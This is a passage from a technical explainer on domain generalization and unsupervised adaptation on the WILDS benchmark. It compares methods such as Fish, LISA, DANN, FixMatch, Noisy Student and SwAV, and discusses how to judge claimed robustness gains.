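Later methods use the domain labels in other ways. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, compare gradients instead of features. A gradient gives the change in the network's weights that would reduce the loss fastest. If the gradients for two domains point in similar directions, one training step helps both, which suggests that the model is learning something the domains share. With G_i as the gradient for domain i, the objective is

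average loss − γ × average over pairs of domains of (G_i · G_j)

The product G_i · G_j is large when the gradients are aligned and negative when they conflict, and γ sets how much alignment counts.

Optimizing this objective directly takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient of a gradient. Fish, the practical algorithm, copies the model and trains the copy on one small batch from each domain in turn. It then moves the original model part of the way towards the copy. Shi and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the resulting update is the ordinary ERM update plus a push towards aligned gradients.

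A small constructed dataset shows what Fish is meant to achieve. One feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain, and each training domain also has its own feature that predicts better there. ERM relied mostly on the domain-specific features, scoring 97% on the training domains and 57% on a new one. Fish scored 93% on both. The example favours Fish because the shared feature is clean and nearly sufficient by itself, which is rarely true in a blurred photo of an animal at night. Shi and colleagues call the WILDS results "competitive" in their abstract, but their introduction makes the stronger claim of "state-of-the-art performance" on 13 datasets from WILDS and DomainBed.

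LISA, the method from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), changes the training data. It builds on mixup, which blends two examples and their labels in random proportions, but uses deliberately chosen pairs. One version blends examples that have the same label but come from different domains, such as impala photos from two cameras. The blended image keeps its label but mixes the two backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting the species.

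The choice of pairs seems to matter. Ordinary mixup, which blends any two examples, did better than LISA on data without misleading correlations, but LISA did best when such correlations were present. Blending only within a single group did worse than LISA because it leaves the link between label and domain intact. The benefit on real data can still be small. LISA classified about one more review correctly for the 10th-percentile Amazon user.

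### Augmentations built on knowledge of the application

Gao and colleagues reported much larger gains from deciding in advance which differences between domains a model should ignore. An augmentation is a random change to a training example that doesn't change its label. Generic augmentations, such as flipping a picture, do little about the differences between cameras or hospitals. Augmentations meant to remove all such differences also remove the ones that help predict the label. Their targeted augmentations randomize the misleading differences and keep the useful ones.

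For the camera traps, the team cuts out each animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera that has photographed the same species. An elephant can appear in front of different trees but not in a Guatemalan forest. For the tumour slides, the team uses stain augmentation, which doesn't change the shapes of the cells. For a third dataset, BirdCalls, which contains recordings from different microphones, the team pastes bird calls onto other recordings from the same region. This changes the microphone noise but keeps the sounds of local insects in the background.

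| Dataset | Training domains | Best competing method | Targeted augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | 75.3 | 90.5 | 15.2 |
| BirdCalls | 9 microphones | 31.8 | 37.8 | 6.0 |
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | 33.3 | 36.5 | 3.2 |

The gains are largest where there are fewest training domains, which fits the paper's theory. Suppose ten properties of a slide vary from hospital to hospital, and only two of them help identify tumours. With three hospitals, the useful and useless properties are correlated by chance, and a model can use the shade of pink as a stand-in for the typical stage of cancer at each hospital. More slides from the same hospitals do not remove this correlation, just as more photographs from the same cameras hardly helped in the American Southwest.

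In the linear model that Gao and colleagues analyze, the problem is underspecified when there are fewer training domains than properties that vary by domain. Randomizing the eight useless properties leaves two to learn about, and three hospitals can be enough for that. CORAL, IRM and Fish have to learn which properties to ignore from the same three hospitals, whereas the augmentation's designer chooses them using knowledge from outside the data.

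With only three datasets, each with a different task, we cannot conclude that the number of domains caused the pattern. Staining is also unusually easy to target, because pathologists know how it varies and a program can imitate that variation. Camera sites differ in more ways, and even the improved macro F1 of 36.5 is well below the 47.0 that ERM scored at familiar cameras.

The augmentations also use information that the WILDS baselines lack. Cutting out the animals requires masks that mark their outlines. The score of 90.5% on Camelyon17 belongs on the leaderboard track that allows colour augmentation. Other networks may not reach that score, since staining augmentations helped Kuhn and Buettner's networks far less. For the product reviews, it is unclear what a developer would randomize, because a reviewer's strictness often does not show in the text.

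### Methods from 2026

Recent work has moved away from making all domains look alike. Nguyen and colleagues divide part of the network into several "experts" and train a router that sets how much each expert contributes for each input. Their method, MESSI, matches features only between domains that rely on the same expert. Savanna cameras could share one set of features and forest cameras another. MESSI improved on strong baselines in DomainBed, but those results do not show how well it would work with the hundreds of cameras in WILDS.

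*Chaos Is a LADDER* tests a related idea on two WILDS datasets. Its method, LADDER, learns one set of features for predicting the label and another for describing the style of a domain, such as its lighting or vegetation. It also trains a separate classifier for each training domain. When images arrive from a new place, LADDER compares their style with that of each training domain and gives the most weight to the classifiers from the most similar domains. This assumes that places that look alike need similar classifiers. LADDER does not update the network for the new place, but it does need unlabeled images from there.

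On the land-use images, LADDER had an average accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 46.7% for ERM in the same experiments. Giving every classifier equal weight produced 49.7%, so most of the improvement did not come from matching styles. Worst-region accuracy rose only from 30.7% to 31.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between ERM's runs.

Style matching mattered more for the camera traps. Accuracy was 42.3% with ERM, 44.4% with equal weights and 61.7% with weights based on style. But macro F1, the official metric, was only slightly higher for LADDER (11.6) than for ERM (11.2), so the accuracy gain was mostly on common labels. ARM-CML, which gives the network a summary of other images from the same camera, had the highest macro F1, at 14.7.

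These scores are far below the official ones because the experiments used a different protocol. For the camera traps, the LADDER team trained on 64 locations instead of 243 and used a loss that gives rare species more weight. This loss may have lowered macro F1 by itself, since ERM's score fell from 31.0 to 26.2 when Koh and colleagues gave every label equal weight. For the land-use images, the team used a ResNet-50 instead of the official baseline's DenseNet-121. The 2021 ERM baseline scored 53.0% on average and 32.3% in the worst region, both above LADDER's published results.

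## Adapting with unlabeled data

A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector developed elsewhere usually has thousands of its own slides, but no pathologist has outlined the tumours on them. Unsupervised adaptation uses such unlabeled examples to prepare a model for the setting where it will be deployed. The WILDS 2.0 update of December 2021 added unlabeled data for testing this, and *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* compares seven adaptation methods on that data. Most did no better than ERM, and the only clear successes were on the tumour slides and the land-use images.

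### What the update added

The unlabeled data come from the training, validation and test domains, and from "extra" domains for which the benchmark has no labeled data.

| Dataset | Training domains | Extra domains | Validation domains | Test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | – | 819,120 | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | 1,799,247 | – | 600,030 | 600,030 |
| FMoW | 11,948 | – | 155,313 | 173,208 |
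| PovertyMap (one of five folds) | 181,948 | – | 24,173 | 55,275 |
| GlobalWheat | 5,997 | 42,445 | 2,000 | 8,997 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 4,052,627 | – | 430,325 | 517,048 |
| CivilComments | – | 1,551,515 | – | – |
| Amazon | – | 2,927,841 | 266,066 | 268,761 |

The extra domains include 3,215 camera traps, 53 wheat-imaging sessions and 21,694 reviewers. No unlabeled example also appears in a labeled test set.

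In most of these applications, inputs are easier to collect than labels. One camera trap can take 10,000 photographs in a month, but identifying the animals takes time and expertise. Hospitals routinely accumulate slides, satellites photograph the whole world, and agricultural institutes collect terabytes of field images. Chemical databases list the structures of millions of molecules that no laboratory has tested with the relevant assays.

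The team left out RxRx1 because unlabeled images for that task are not typically available, and Py150 because code always comes with its labels, since the next token is already in the file. The same reasoning might have excluded Amazon, because every review comes with a star rating, but the team kept the dataset and removed the ratings, citing the wide use of unlabeled text in sentiment analysis. The Amazon experiments therefore test the methods more than they reflect what a shop would do.

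The unlabeled data sometimes differ from the labeled data in ways that matter for adaptation. Half of the labeled tissue patches contain tumour, but the team drew the unlabeled patches at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal. Of the unlabeled camera-trap photographs, 108,452 (13%) show species absent from the labeled training and test sets.

Using unlabeled data from the test domains also makes the task easier than the original. A company could adapt its tumour detector to each hospital, but it would first need slides from that hospital and would end up with a separate model for each one. The camera-trap data allow only a weaker form of adaptation, because none of the unlabeled photographs come from the test cameras.

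### Matching features between domains

Domain-invariant methods are designed to give training and target data similar features. CORAL uses the same penalty as before, but here the penalty compares labeled with unlabeled data.

DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, replaces these fixed statistics with a second classifier. One network turns each patch into features, a label classifier predicts tumour or normal from them, and a domain classifier predicts whether the patch is from the labeled or the unlabeled data. Each training step works as follows:

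1. The feature network processes a batch of labeled patches from the training hospitals and a batch of unlabeled patches from the new one.
2. The domain classifier predicts the origin of each patch, and training adjusts it to lower its own loss, L_dom.
3. The label classifier makes predictions for the labeled patches only. Training adjusts this classifier and the feature network to lower

average label loss − λ × L_dom

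The minus sign means the feature network improves its objective by making the domain classifier worse. If the features contain no trace of the hospital and the two batches are equally large, the domain classifier's best prediction is 50% for each origin, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The label loss keeps the network from reaching that point by discarding all information, because lowering the label loss requires features that predict tumours in the training data.

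Xu and colleagues (2019) observed that networks tend to produce features with smaller norms, or lengths, for target images than for training images. Their method, adaptive feature norm (AFN), pushes the norms in both domains towards larger values. The WILDS team lists AFN among newer methods that may do better than CORAL and DANN, but the published comparison does not include it.

### Training on the model's own predictions

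In self-training, a model labels the unlabeled examples itself and trains on those labels. The simplest version, Pseudo-Label (Lee, 2013), updates the labels at every training step. The WILDS implementation ignores examples that the model labels with confidence below a threshold. It also gradually raises the weight of the pseudolabels over the first 40% of training, because a model's early predictions are mostly wrong.

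FixMatch (Sohn and colleagues, 2020) uses two altered versions of each unlabeled image. The weak version is at most a mirror image. The strong version also undergoes two random changes, such as a rotation or a shift in colour, and has a square blanked out. If the model predicts class ŷ for the weak version with confidence p, and τ is the threshold, the image adds this term to the loss:

1[p ≥ τ] × ℓ(f(strong version), ŷ)

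The first factor is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The model learns to give the distorted image the same label as the clean one.

Noisy Student (Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two kinds of alteration but changes its pseudolabels far less often:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the labeled images until it stops improving.
2. Use the teacher to label every unlabeled image from its weak version, and keep these labels fixed.
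3. Train a new model, the student, on the labeled and pseudolabeled images together. The student receives strong versions, and dropout randomly switches off half of the features that reach its last layer.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat steps 2 and 3 once.

The student can improve on its teacher because it has a harder task. Suppose the teacher correctly recognizes a tumour in a patch from the new hospital. The student has to reach the same answer when the colours have shifted and some features are missing, so it cannot depend on one shade of pink. But if the teacher wrongly calls most dark purple patches tumours, the student learns that mistake too. Noisy Student has no confidence threshold, so doubtful labels get the same weight in training as confident ones.

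### Pre-training on unlabeled images and text

Self-supervised methods first train the network on a task whose answers come from the unlabeled data, then train it on the real labels, so they don't depend on the model's guesses.

SwAV (Caron and colleagues, 2020) does this for images. It makes several views of each image by cropping, flipping or blurring it, or by changing or removing its colours. The network turns each view into features and compares them with learned reference points called prototypes. SwAV assigns each view to the prototypes it resembles, while spreading the batch evenly over all of them so that the network cannot put everything in one group. Training then adjusts the network to predict one view's assignment from another view of the same image.

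SwAV trains a network to give different views of the same image the same prototype assignment. If one view of a tissue patch is pink and another is grey, colour is of little use for this, but the shape of the nuclei is visible in both. The WILDS team ran SwAV on the unlabeled images with about ten prototypes per class, then added a new classifier and trained the whole network on the labeled images.

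For text, the team used masked language modelling, which selects 15% of the tokens in a review, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and trains the model to recover the originals. The model needs some knowledge of the world to recover "pound" in a sentence about Britain's currency, and grammar to recover "of". DistilBERT was already pre-trained this way on general text, so the experiment tests whether 1,000 more steps on reviews or comments help.

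### The results

For each method and dataset, the team tried ten random combinations of settings and chose among them using the labeled OOD validation set. Methods that used unlabeled data received about twice as much computation as ERM. For SwAV and masked language modelling, the team pre-trained with default settings and tuned only the later training on labeled data.

The table shows OOD results on the official metrics, with standard deviations across runs (or across folds for PovertyMap) in parentheses. On the four image datasets, every method except the one in the first row used strong augmentation, so the second row is the fair baseline for the other methods. The Amazon experiments used no augmentation.

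| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | PovertyMap | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 30.6 (1.1) | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) | 0.50 (0.07) | 54.2 (0.8) |
| ERM, augmentation | 32.2 (1.2) | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 0.49 (0.06) | – |
| CORAL | 27.9 (0.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) | 0.36 (0.08) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| DANN | 31.9 (1.4) | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) | 0.33 (0.10) | 53.3 (0.0) |
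| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 (0.4) | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) | – | 52.3 (1.1) |
| FixMatch | 31.0 (1.3) | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 0.30 (0.11) | – |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 (0.7) | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 0.42 (0.11) | – |
| SwAV | 29.0 (2.0) | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 0.45 (0.05) | – |
| Masked language modelling | – | – | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) |
| ERM with the hidden labels | 44.0 (2.3) | – | 58.7 (1.4) | – | 56.4 (0.8) |

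On the tumour slides, augmentation that included random colour changes raised ERM's accuracy by 11.2 points without unlabeled data. With unlabeled data, SwAV improved on that result by 9.4 points and Noisy Student by 4.7. If each method was run ten times, as in the original benchmark, these gains are about four and two standard errors, so SwAV's is very unlikely to be due to chance and Noisy Student's is probably not due to chance either.

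Both methods also reduced the standard deviation across runs from 7.4 points to about 2. With augmentation, accuracy at the new hospital varied much more across the methods (67.7% to 91.4%) than in-distribution accuracy did (86.9% to 93.2%).

Some of SwAV's gain may come from pre-training itself rather than from seeing the test hospital's slides. The Camelyon17 network starts from random weights, and SwAV was the only method there that pre-trained it. Running SwAV on unlabeled patches from the three training hospitals would show how much the test hospital's slides contribute, but the experiments used only patches from the test hospital. Gao and colleagues later reached 90.5% with stain augmentation and no slides from that hospital, so a developer who knows how staining varies may not need to collect slides from the new site.

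On the land-use images, Noisy Student raised worst-region accuracy by 3.0 points, which is about three standard errors with three runs per method. The team also counts SwAV as a success here, but its gain of 1.5 points is no larger than the standard deviation across ERM's runs.

Both gains are small compared with the gain from labels. For FMoW, the team had kept the labels of the "unlabeled" images, and ERM trained with them reached 58.7%. Noisy Student closed only about an eighth of the gap between 34.8% and 58.7%. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of labels, because the ERM model trained on 173,208 additional labeled images, more than twice the size of the original training set. But the methods for unlabeled data had the same images and left most of the useful information in them unused.

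No method beat ERM on the camera traps, where labels for the extra photographs would again have made a large difference. With them, macro F1 rose from 32.2 to 44.0, close to the 47.0 that ordinary ERM scores at familiar cameras. None of these photographs came from the test cameras. A conservation project could therefore gain a lot from labeling pictures from many other sites, even if it cannot label any from the site where it will use the model. (The team left out the species that the labeled data lack, which a project would first have to identify.)

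In poverty mapping, every method lowered the correlation, and augmentation had no clear effect. Self-training is poorly suited to predicting a number, because there is no most likely class to use as a label. SwAV does not have that problem, because its pre-training does not depend on the final task, but its correlation was also 0.04 below ERM's. That difference is smaller than the variation between folds, but the result does not justify SwAV's pre-training, which took three days on four graphics processors for each dataset.

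For the product reviews, even the test users' own ratings helped little. Using the 2.9 million rated reviews by other people instead, more than ten times as many, gave a score of 54.7%, only half a point above ERM. Reviews without ratings indicate even less about how strict each person is.

Results on the remaining datasets were no better. On the wheat images, ERM scored 50.5%, Noisy Student 49.3% and Pseudo-Label 42.7%. On the molecules, average precision was 28.3 with ERM, 27.5 with Noisy Student and about 20 with DANN and Pseudo-Label. On the online comments, worst-group accuracy was 66.9% with Pseudo-Label and 65.7% with masked language modelling, both within the variation around ERM's 66.6%.

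### Why methods that succeed elsewhere failed here

To check whether poor implementations had caused these results, the team ran the same code on DomainNet, a standard adaptation benchmark. The model trained on labeled photographs and unlabeled sketches, then was tested on recognizing objects in sketches. The table shows each method's gain or loss, in points, compared with ERM with augmentation.

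| Method | DomainNet | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| DANN | +3.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | +0.2 | −14.3 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| FixMatch | +14.3 | −11.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Noisy Student | +3.8 | +4.7 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| SwAV | +2.3 | +9.4 | +1.5 | −3.2 |

Every method except CORAL beat ERM on the sketches, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation. A developer who chose a method by its DomainNet score would have picked FixMatch, which lost 11 points on the tumour slides.

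*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* suggests that FixMatch performs poorly because it updates its pseudolabels at every step from the start of training. Noisy Student generates pseudolabels only after its teacher has converged on the labeled data. If an early FixMatch model labels most of the new hospital's patches as normal, it immediately trains on those labels and becomes more confident in them.

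This is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways too. Noisy Student uses dropout and trains several models in succession. The implementations also differ in how they handle batch normalization, a step inside the network that rescales features by their mean and spread in the current batch. FixMatch, Pseudo-Label, CORAL and DANN all normalized labeled and unlabeled images together, at least in part, while Noisy Student and SwAV normalized them separately. Joint normalization could change what the network learns when the two sets have different stains, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since FixMatch also used it on DomainNet and did very well there.

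The network's initial weights may also matter. For DomainNet it started with ImageNet weights and could already recognize many objects, whereas for Camelyon17 it started with random weights, so its early pseudolabels would have been close to guesses. This too explains only part of the pattern, because FixMatch also fell below ERM on the land-use images, where the network started with ImageNet weights.

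A confidence threshold filters out bad pseudolabels only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The land-use model is often confident when it misclassifies images from Africa, so many wrong labels would pass the threshold for the region that determines the score.

Choosing hyperparameters was also easier on DomainNet. Following common practice, the team used labeled sketches, which a developer without target labels would not have. On WILDS it used validation domains that differ from the test domains, such as a fourth hospital when the test is on a fifth. Adaptation methods have more hyperparameters than ERM, so they suffer more when validation performance is a poor guide to test performance.

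For the camera traps, the team notes that FixMatch was originally tested on labeled and unlabeled images from the same distribution, while here the two sets come from different cameras. That difference may be part of the explanation, although the paper's appendix describes the two sets of cameras as very similar. The species missing from the labeled data probably also cause trouble, because a self-training method has to label each of those animals as some other species or label the image as empty.

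Augmentation is the main obstacle to using these methods outside ordinary photographs. FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV all assume that an altered input keeps its label. But cropping a wheat image can remove some of the heads that the model is supposed to find, and nobody has established alterations for molecules that are as reliable as those for photographs. The team therefore ran Noisy Student without augmentation on the wheat and molecule datasets and did not run FixMatch or SwAV on either.

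Masked language modelling needs no such alterations, and earlier researchers had found that further training with it helps on biomedical and computer-science papers. Online comments and product reviews are probably closer to the text on which BERT-type models first trained, so there was less left to learn. The scores also depend on particular groups and users, and improving how a model handles language in general may not help most with those.

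WILDS records which camera or user each example came from, but CORAL and DANN did not use this information. They treated all the labeled data as one domain and all the unlabeled data as another. The team suggests that methods designed for several source and target domains could do better.

### Why pre-training can help without matching the domains

SwAV's success on the tumour slides is surprising given the reasoning behind CORAL and DANN, because nothing in its objective makes features from different hospitals similar. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the success of contrastive pre-training, the family of methods that includes SwAV. Several of them also worked on WILDS 2.0.

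On standard adaptation benchmarks, they found that contrastive pre-training matched or beat strong methods such as DANN while leaving the domains easy to tell apart, so good transfer does not require features to be identical across domains. On DomainNet, a classifier that predicted an image's domain from its features was wrong 8% of the time with contrastive pre-training and 14% with DANN.

Their simplest example has four kinds of image: clock sketches, butterfly sketches, clock photos and butterfly photos. Only the sketches have labels, and the goal is to classify the photos. Random crops and colour changes can make one kind of image resemble another. An altered image still looks like its own kind with probability ρ, like the same object in the other style with probability α, like the other object in the same style with probability β, and like the other object in the other style with probability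 γ.

Apart from a constant, there are three basic patterns that a feature can follow over the four kinds. Contrastive training favours the patterns that survive alteration best, and the following quantities measure how well each does:

- **Object** (clocks positive, butterflies negative): (ρ − β) + (α − γ)
- **Style** (sketches positive, photos negative): (ρ − α) + (β − γ)
- **Mixed** (clock sketches and butterfly photos positive, the other two negative): (ρ − β) − (α − γ)

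The mixed pattern is the dangerous one because it separates clocks from butterflies perfectly among sketches but gives the opposite answer for every photo. The labels can't be used to detect this problem. If ρ is larger than α and β, and both of those are larger than γ, the mixed pattern is the weakest of the three. A network with room for only the constant and two other patterns then drops it. The classifier learns from the object pattern, which also works for photos, and the style pattern does no harm because it has the same value for every sketch.

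The condition means that alterations should turn a clock photo into something like a clock sketch, or something like a butterfly photo, more often than into something like a butterfly sketch. Shen and colleagues estimated these probabilities from how often a classifier confused the different kinds of real images. Ratios of the estimates explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy on DomainNet. When they chose pre-training images that made the ratios less favourable, accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

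The theory fits the WILDS results reasonably well. Colour changes can make a patch from one hospital look like a patch from another without altering the cells, so α should be high for tumour slides. No crop or colour change can turn the background of a forest camera's photos into savanna, so α should be lower for camera traps. Applying the theory to WILDS is an extrapolation, because it was tested on sketches, photographs and categories of objects, not on images from different hospitals or camera traps.

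It also suggests combining pre-training with augmentations that do connect the domains, as *Connect Later* (2024) does. Pre-training with generic augmentations gave inconsistent OOD results across its datasets, as it had in WILDS 2.0, so *Connect Later* adds targeted augmentations when training on the labeled data. Self-training with pseudolabels from a model that had used the same targeted augmentations did no better than this combination, so the pre-training seems to contribute something. The developer still has to know how the domains differ, but can use the unlabeled target data to find out.

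### When the labels change in frequency

Matching features across domains can do harm if the class proportions differ. The tumour data are an extreme case, where tumour makes up 50% of the labeled patches and about 5% of the unlabeled ones.

Suppose DANN gave the features the same distribution in the labeled and unlabeled sets, and the classifier was right about every labeled patch. Half of the labeled patches contain tumour, so the classifier would flag half of the unlabeled patches too, although only 5% of them contain tumour. Even if it found all of those, it would also flag 45 of every 95 normal patches. On a balanced test set from the same hospital, its accuracy could be at most about 76%, below the 82.0% of ERM with augmentation. DANN scored 68.4%. In practice the penalty only pushes the features towards a match, and the experiments did not isolate the effect of the differing tumour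 rates, but it could account for much of the gap between DANN and ERM.

*RLSbench* (2023) examines the problem by varying how much the label frequencies change. Popular adaptation methods often beat a model trained only on source data when the frequencies stayed the same, but did worse than that model under severe changes. With two corrections, several of these methods, including FixMatch, did significantly better than the source-only model.

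The first correction balances the classes during training. For the unlabeled data it has to rely on pseudolabels, drawing examples so that each predicted class appears about equally often. The second adjusts the final classifier. If p(y) is the frequency of class y in training and q(y) its estimated frequency in the target domain, the adjusted probability is proportional to

(original probability of y) × q(y) / p(y)

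If a model trained on balanced data assigns a patch an 80% probability of tumour, the adjusted probability is about 17% at a hospital where only 5% of patches contain tumour. This adjustment would prevent many false alarms on whole slides, but it would probably lower the score on Camelyon17-WILDS, because the labeled test patches are balanced even though the unlabeled patches from the same hospital are not. A developer working on that benchmark would want only the first correction.

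Methods designed for changing label frequencies often failed to beat the source-only model and did significantly worse than the ordinary methods did with these two corrections.

### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts an already trained model to the inputs it receives, without further training on source data. One of the simplest methods, BN-adapt, recomputes the means and variances used in batch normalization from the new hospital's or camera's images. It needs no labels and very little computation. The two corrections in *RLSbench* improved BN-adapt along with other methods, which suggests that it too is vulnerable to changes in label frequency. For example, if almost all of a new camera's images are empty frames, BN-adapt computes its statistics almost entirely from empty frames.

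ARM-CML and LADDER, described in the previous section, also use unlabeled inputs from the new place.

Unlabeled data can also help a developer describe a model's uncertainty at a new site. In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A simple version uses labeled calibration photographs to set a probability threshold. If the model gave the correct species a probability above 3% in 90% of those photographs, the set for a new photograph includes every species with a probability of at least 3%. The 90% rate holds when the new photographs come from the same distribution as the calibration photographs. At a new camera, the model tends to give the correct species a lower probability, so the sets will miss it more often.

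Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabeled photographs to reduce this loss of coverage. The score for the correct species is unknown at the new camera, but the model scores every possible species, so the correct one's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They use these limits to derive an upper bound on the average loss of coverage over all target rates. Their algorithm then reweights the calibration photographs to minimize this bound.

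The bound can be loose because the lowest and highest scores are often far apart. Correia and Louizos therefore also try two narrower limits, one from labels drawn at random and the other from labels drawn according to the model's probabilities. These limits worked well in practice, but the true scores are not guaranteed to fall between them. Correia and Louizos evaluated the method on iWildCam and on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. The method does not change the model's first choice of species, so it cannot raise macro F1, but an ecologist could use the sets to decide which photographs a person should check.

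## Judging a claimed improvement

A method can raise a WILDS score without making a model less sensitive to the shift. The model may be better at the task with or without the shift, or its developers may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. The benchmark's rules are meant to help readers tell these cases apart.

### The rules and the leaderboard

Koh and colleagues set up two leaderboards. On the main one, everyone uses the standard data and the default network for each dataset, so a difference in scores should come from the training method. The other is for new architectures and for models pretrained on outside data. Developers should choose their models on the out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set and use the OOD test set only for the final evaluation. They should report both in-distribution and OOD scores, and run a method ten times on Camelyon17 because results on that dataset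 vary so much between runs.

Koh and colleagues would count a large gain on one type of shift as a substantial advance, so a method does not have to do best on every dataset. They encourage testing a method on every dataset to which it applies, but they consider it an open question whether any single method can do well on all ten.

MillionTrees, a later benchmark that follows the WILDS format, publishes more detailed rules in *Submissions*, and two of them are worth checking in a WILDS paper too. Developers may not add the validation data to the training set after choosing their settings. Doing so on Camelyon17 would give the model a fourth training hospital. Standard entries also may not use batch statistics from the test images, because that would adapt the model to the test domain, as BN-adapt does. Both practices can make sense in a real deployment, but the resulting scores are not comparable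 with those of methods that followed the rules.

The leaderboard may no longer reliably show the best current methods. In March 2026, Koh and colleagues still invited submissions on the WILDS home page and described the benchmark as under active development. But as of April 2025, the WILDS code had last changed on 26 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A recent paper that claims to beat the leaderboard may therefore have beaten only old entries, and readers have to check for themselves whether it followed the rules.

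### Why a paper should report both scores

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared each model's ID score with its OOD score. On many shifts, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns 50% accuracy into 0 and 84% accuracy into about 1. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change, which makes the trend much straighter.

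Suppose that ordinary models on some dataset follow this line with a = 1 and b = −0.5, and that two new methods report these results:

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy predicted by the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.0 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Method A | 84.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Method B | 80.0 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

Method A has the larger OOD gain, 5.6 points, but its ID accuracy predicts all of it. A bigger network that also reached 84% ID accuracy would probably do as well on the shifted data. Method B gains 3.6 points, and its ID accuracy predicts none of this gain. Taori and colleagues call such an excess over the line "effective robustness".

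The ID-OOD gap alone can't distinguish the two cases. Method A narrows the gap from 16.6 to 15.0 points while staying on the line, and an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy would have a gap of only 11.7 points.

A hospital choosing between the two should still prefer method A, which is more accurate on the new data. Miller and colleagues accept better ID performance as a valid route to better OOD performance, but they want papers that take this route to compare their method with other ways of raising ID performance, such as a different architecture or training schedule. A paper that claims a separate gain in robustness should show that its model lies above the line, preferably in a scatter plot with many baseline models.

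Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why such lines occur. Imagine two classes whose examples form round, bell-shaped clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without any knowledge of that direction, it is very likely that

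Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks as 1/√d. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects its predictions. All such classifiers then lose accuracy in the same predictable way.

The theory also suggests that a method can rise above the line only if its training includes some information about the direction of the change, which broader pretraining data might supply. Stain augmentation provides such information, because the developer knows in advance that colours differ between hospitals. Real images are much more complicated than these clouds, so only experiments can show whether a particular dataset follows a line.

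### Datasets where the line is weak or absent

Miller and colleagues studied three WILDS datasets. The table shows R², the share of variation in the transformed OOD scores that the line explains.

| Dataset and models | R² |
|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.98 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.40 |

On FMoW, the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy holds for both average and worst-region accuracy. Changing hyperparameters, training longer and varying the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images only moved models along the line. Pretraining on ImageNet improved both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy but did not lift models above the line. A claim of greater robustness on FMoW can therefore be tested by checking whether the model lies above it.

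On iWildCam, pretrained networks follow a different line from networks trained from scratch, so a fair baseline needs the same pretraining as the new method. Even then, a model above the line may not be the best available. Fine-tuned models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to lie above the line for models without it, but the models with the highest ID and OOD scores did not use it. The scores are also imprecise, because many species have ten or fewer test photographs.

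On Camelyon17, ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a precise linear trend. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten runs of each model left R² almost unchanged at 0.39, so random variation between training runs cannot be the whole explanation. ImageNet pretraining did not make the trend more precise either. Colour augmentation raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over runs, but all the augmented models had fairly high ID accuracy, so the trend may not hold for less accurate ones.

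Part of the reason may be that all the test patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this with ordinary object photographs by building a large test set from altered copies of a few pictures. The fewer original pictures they used, the more the models' OOD scores scattered around the line. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

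For the tumour data, then, a higher ID score is weak evidence of better performance at a new hospital, and a higher OOD score may depend on those ten slides. The WILDS *get started* page advises against developing a method on Camelyon17 alone. The study did not include the other seven WILDS datasets, so a paper that uses them should show how its own baselines behave.

### What large pretrained models achieve

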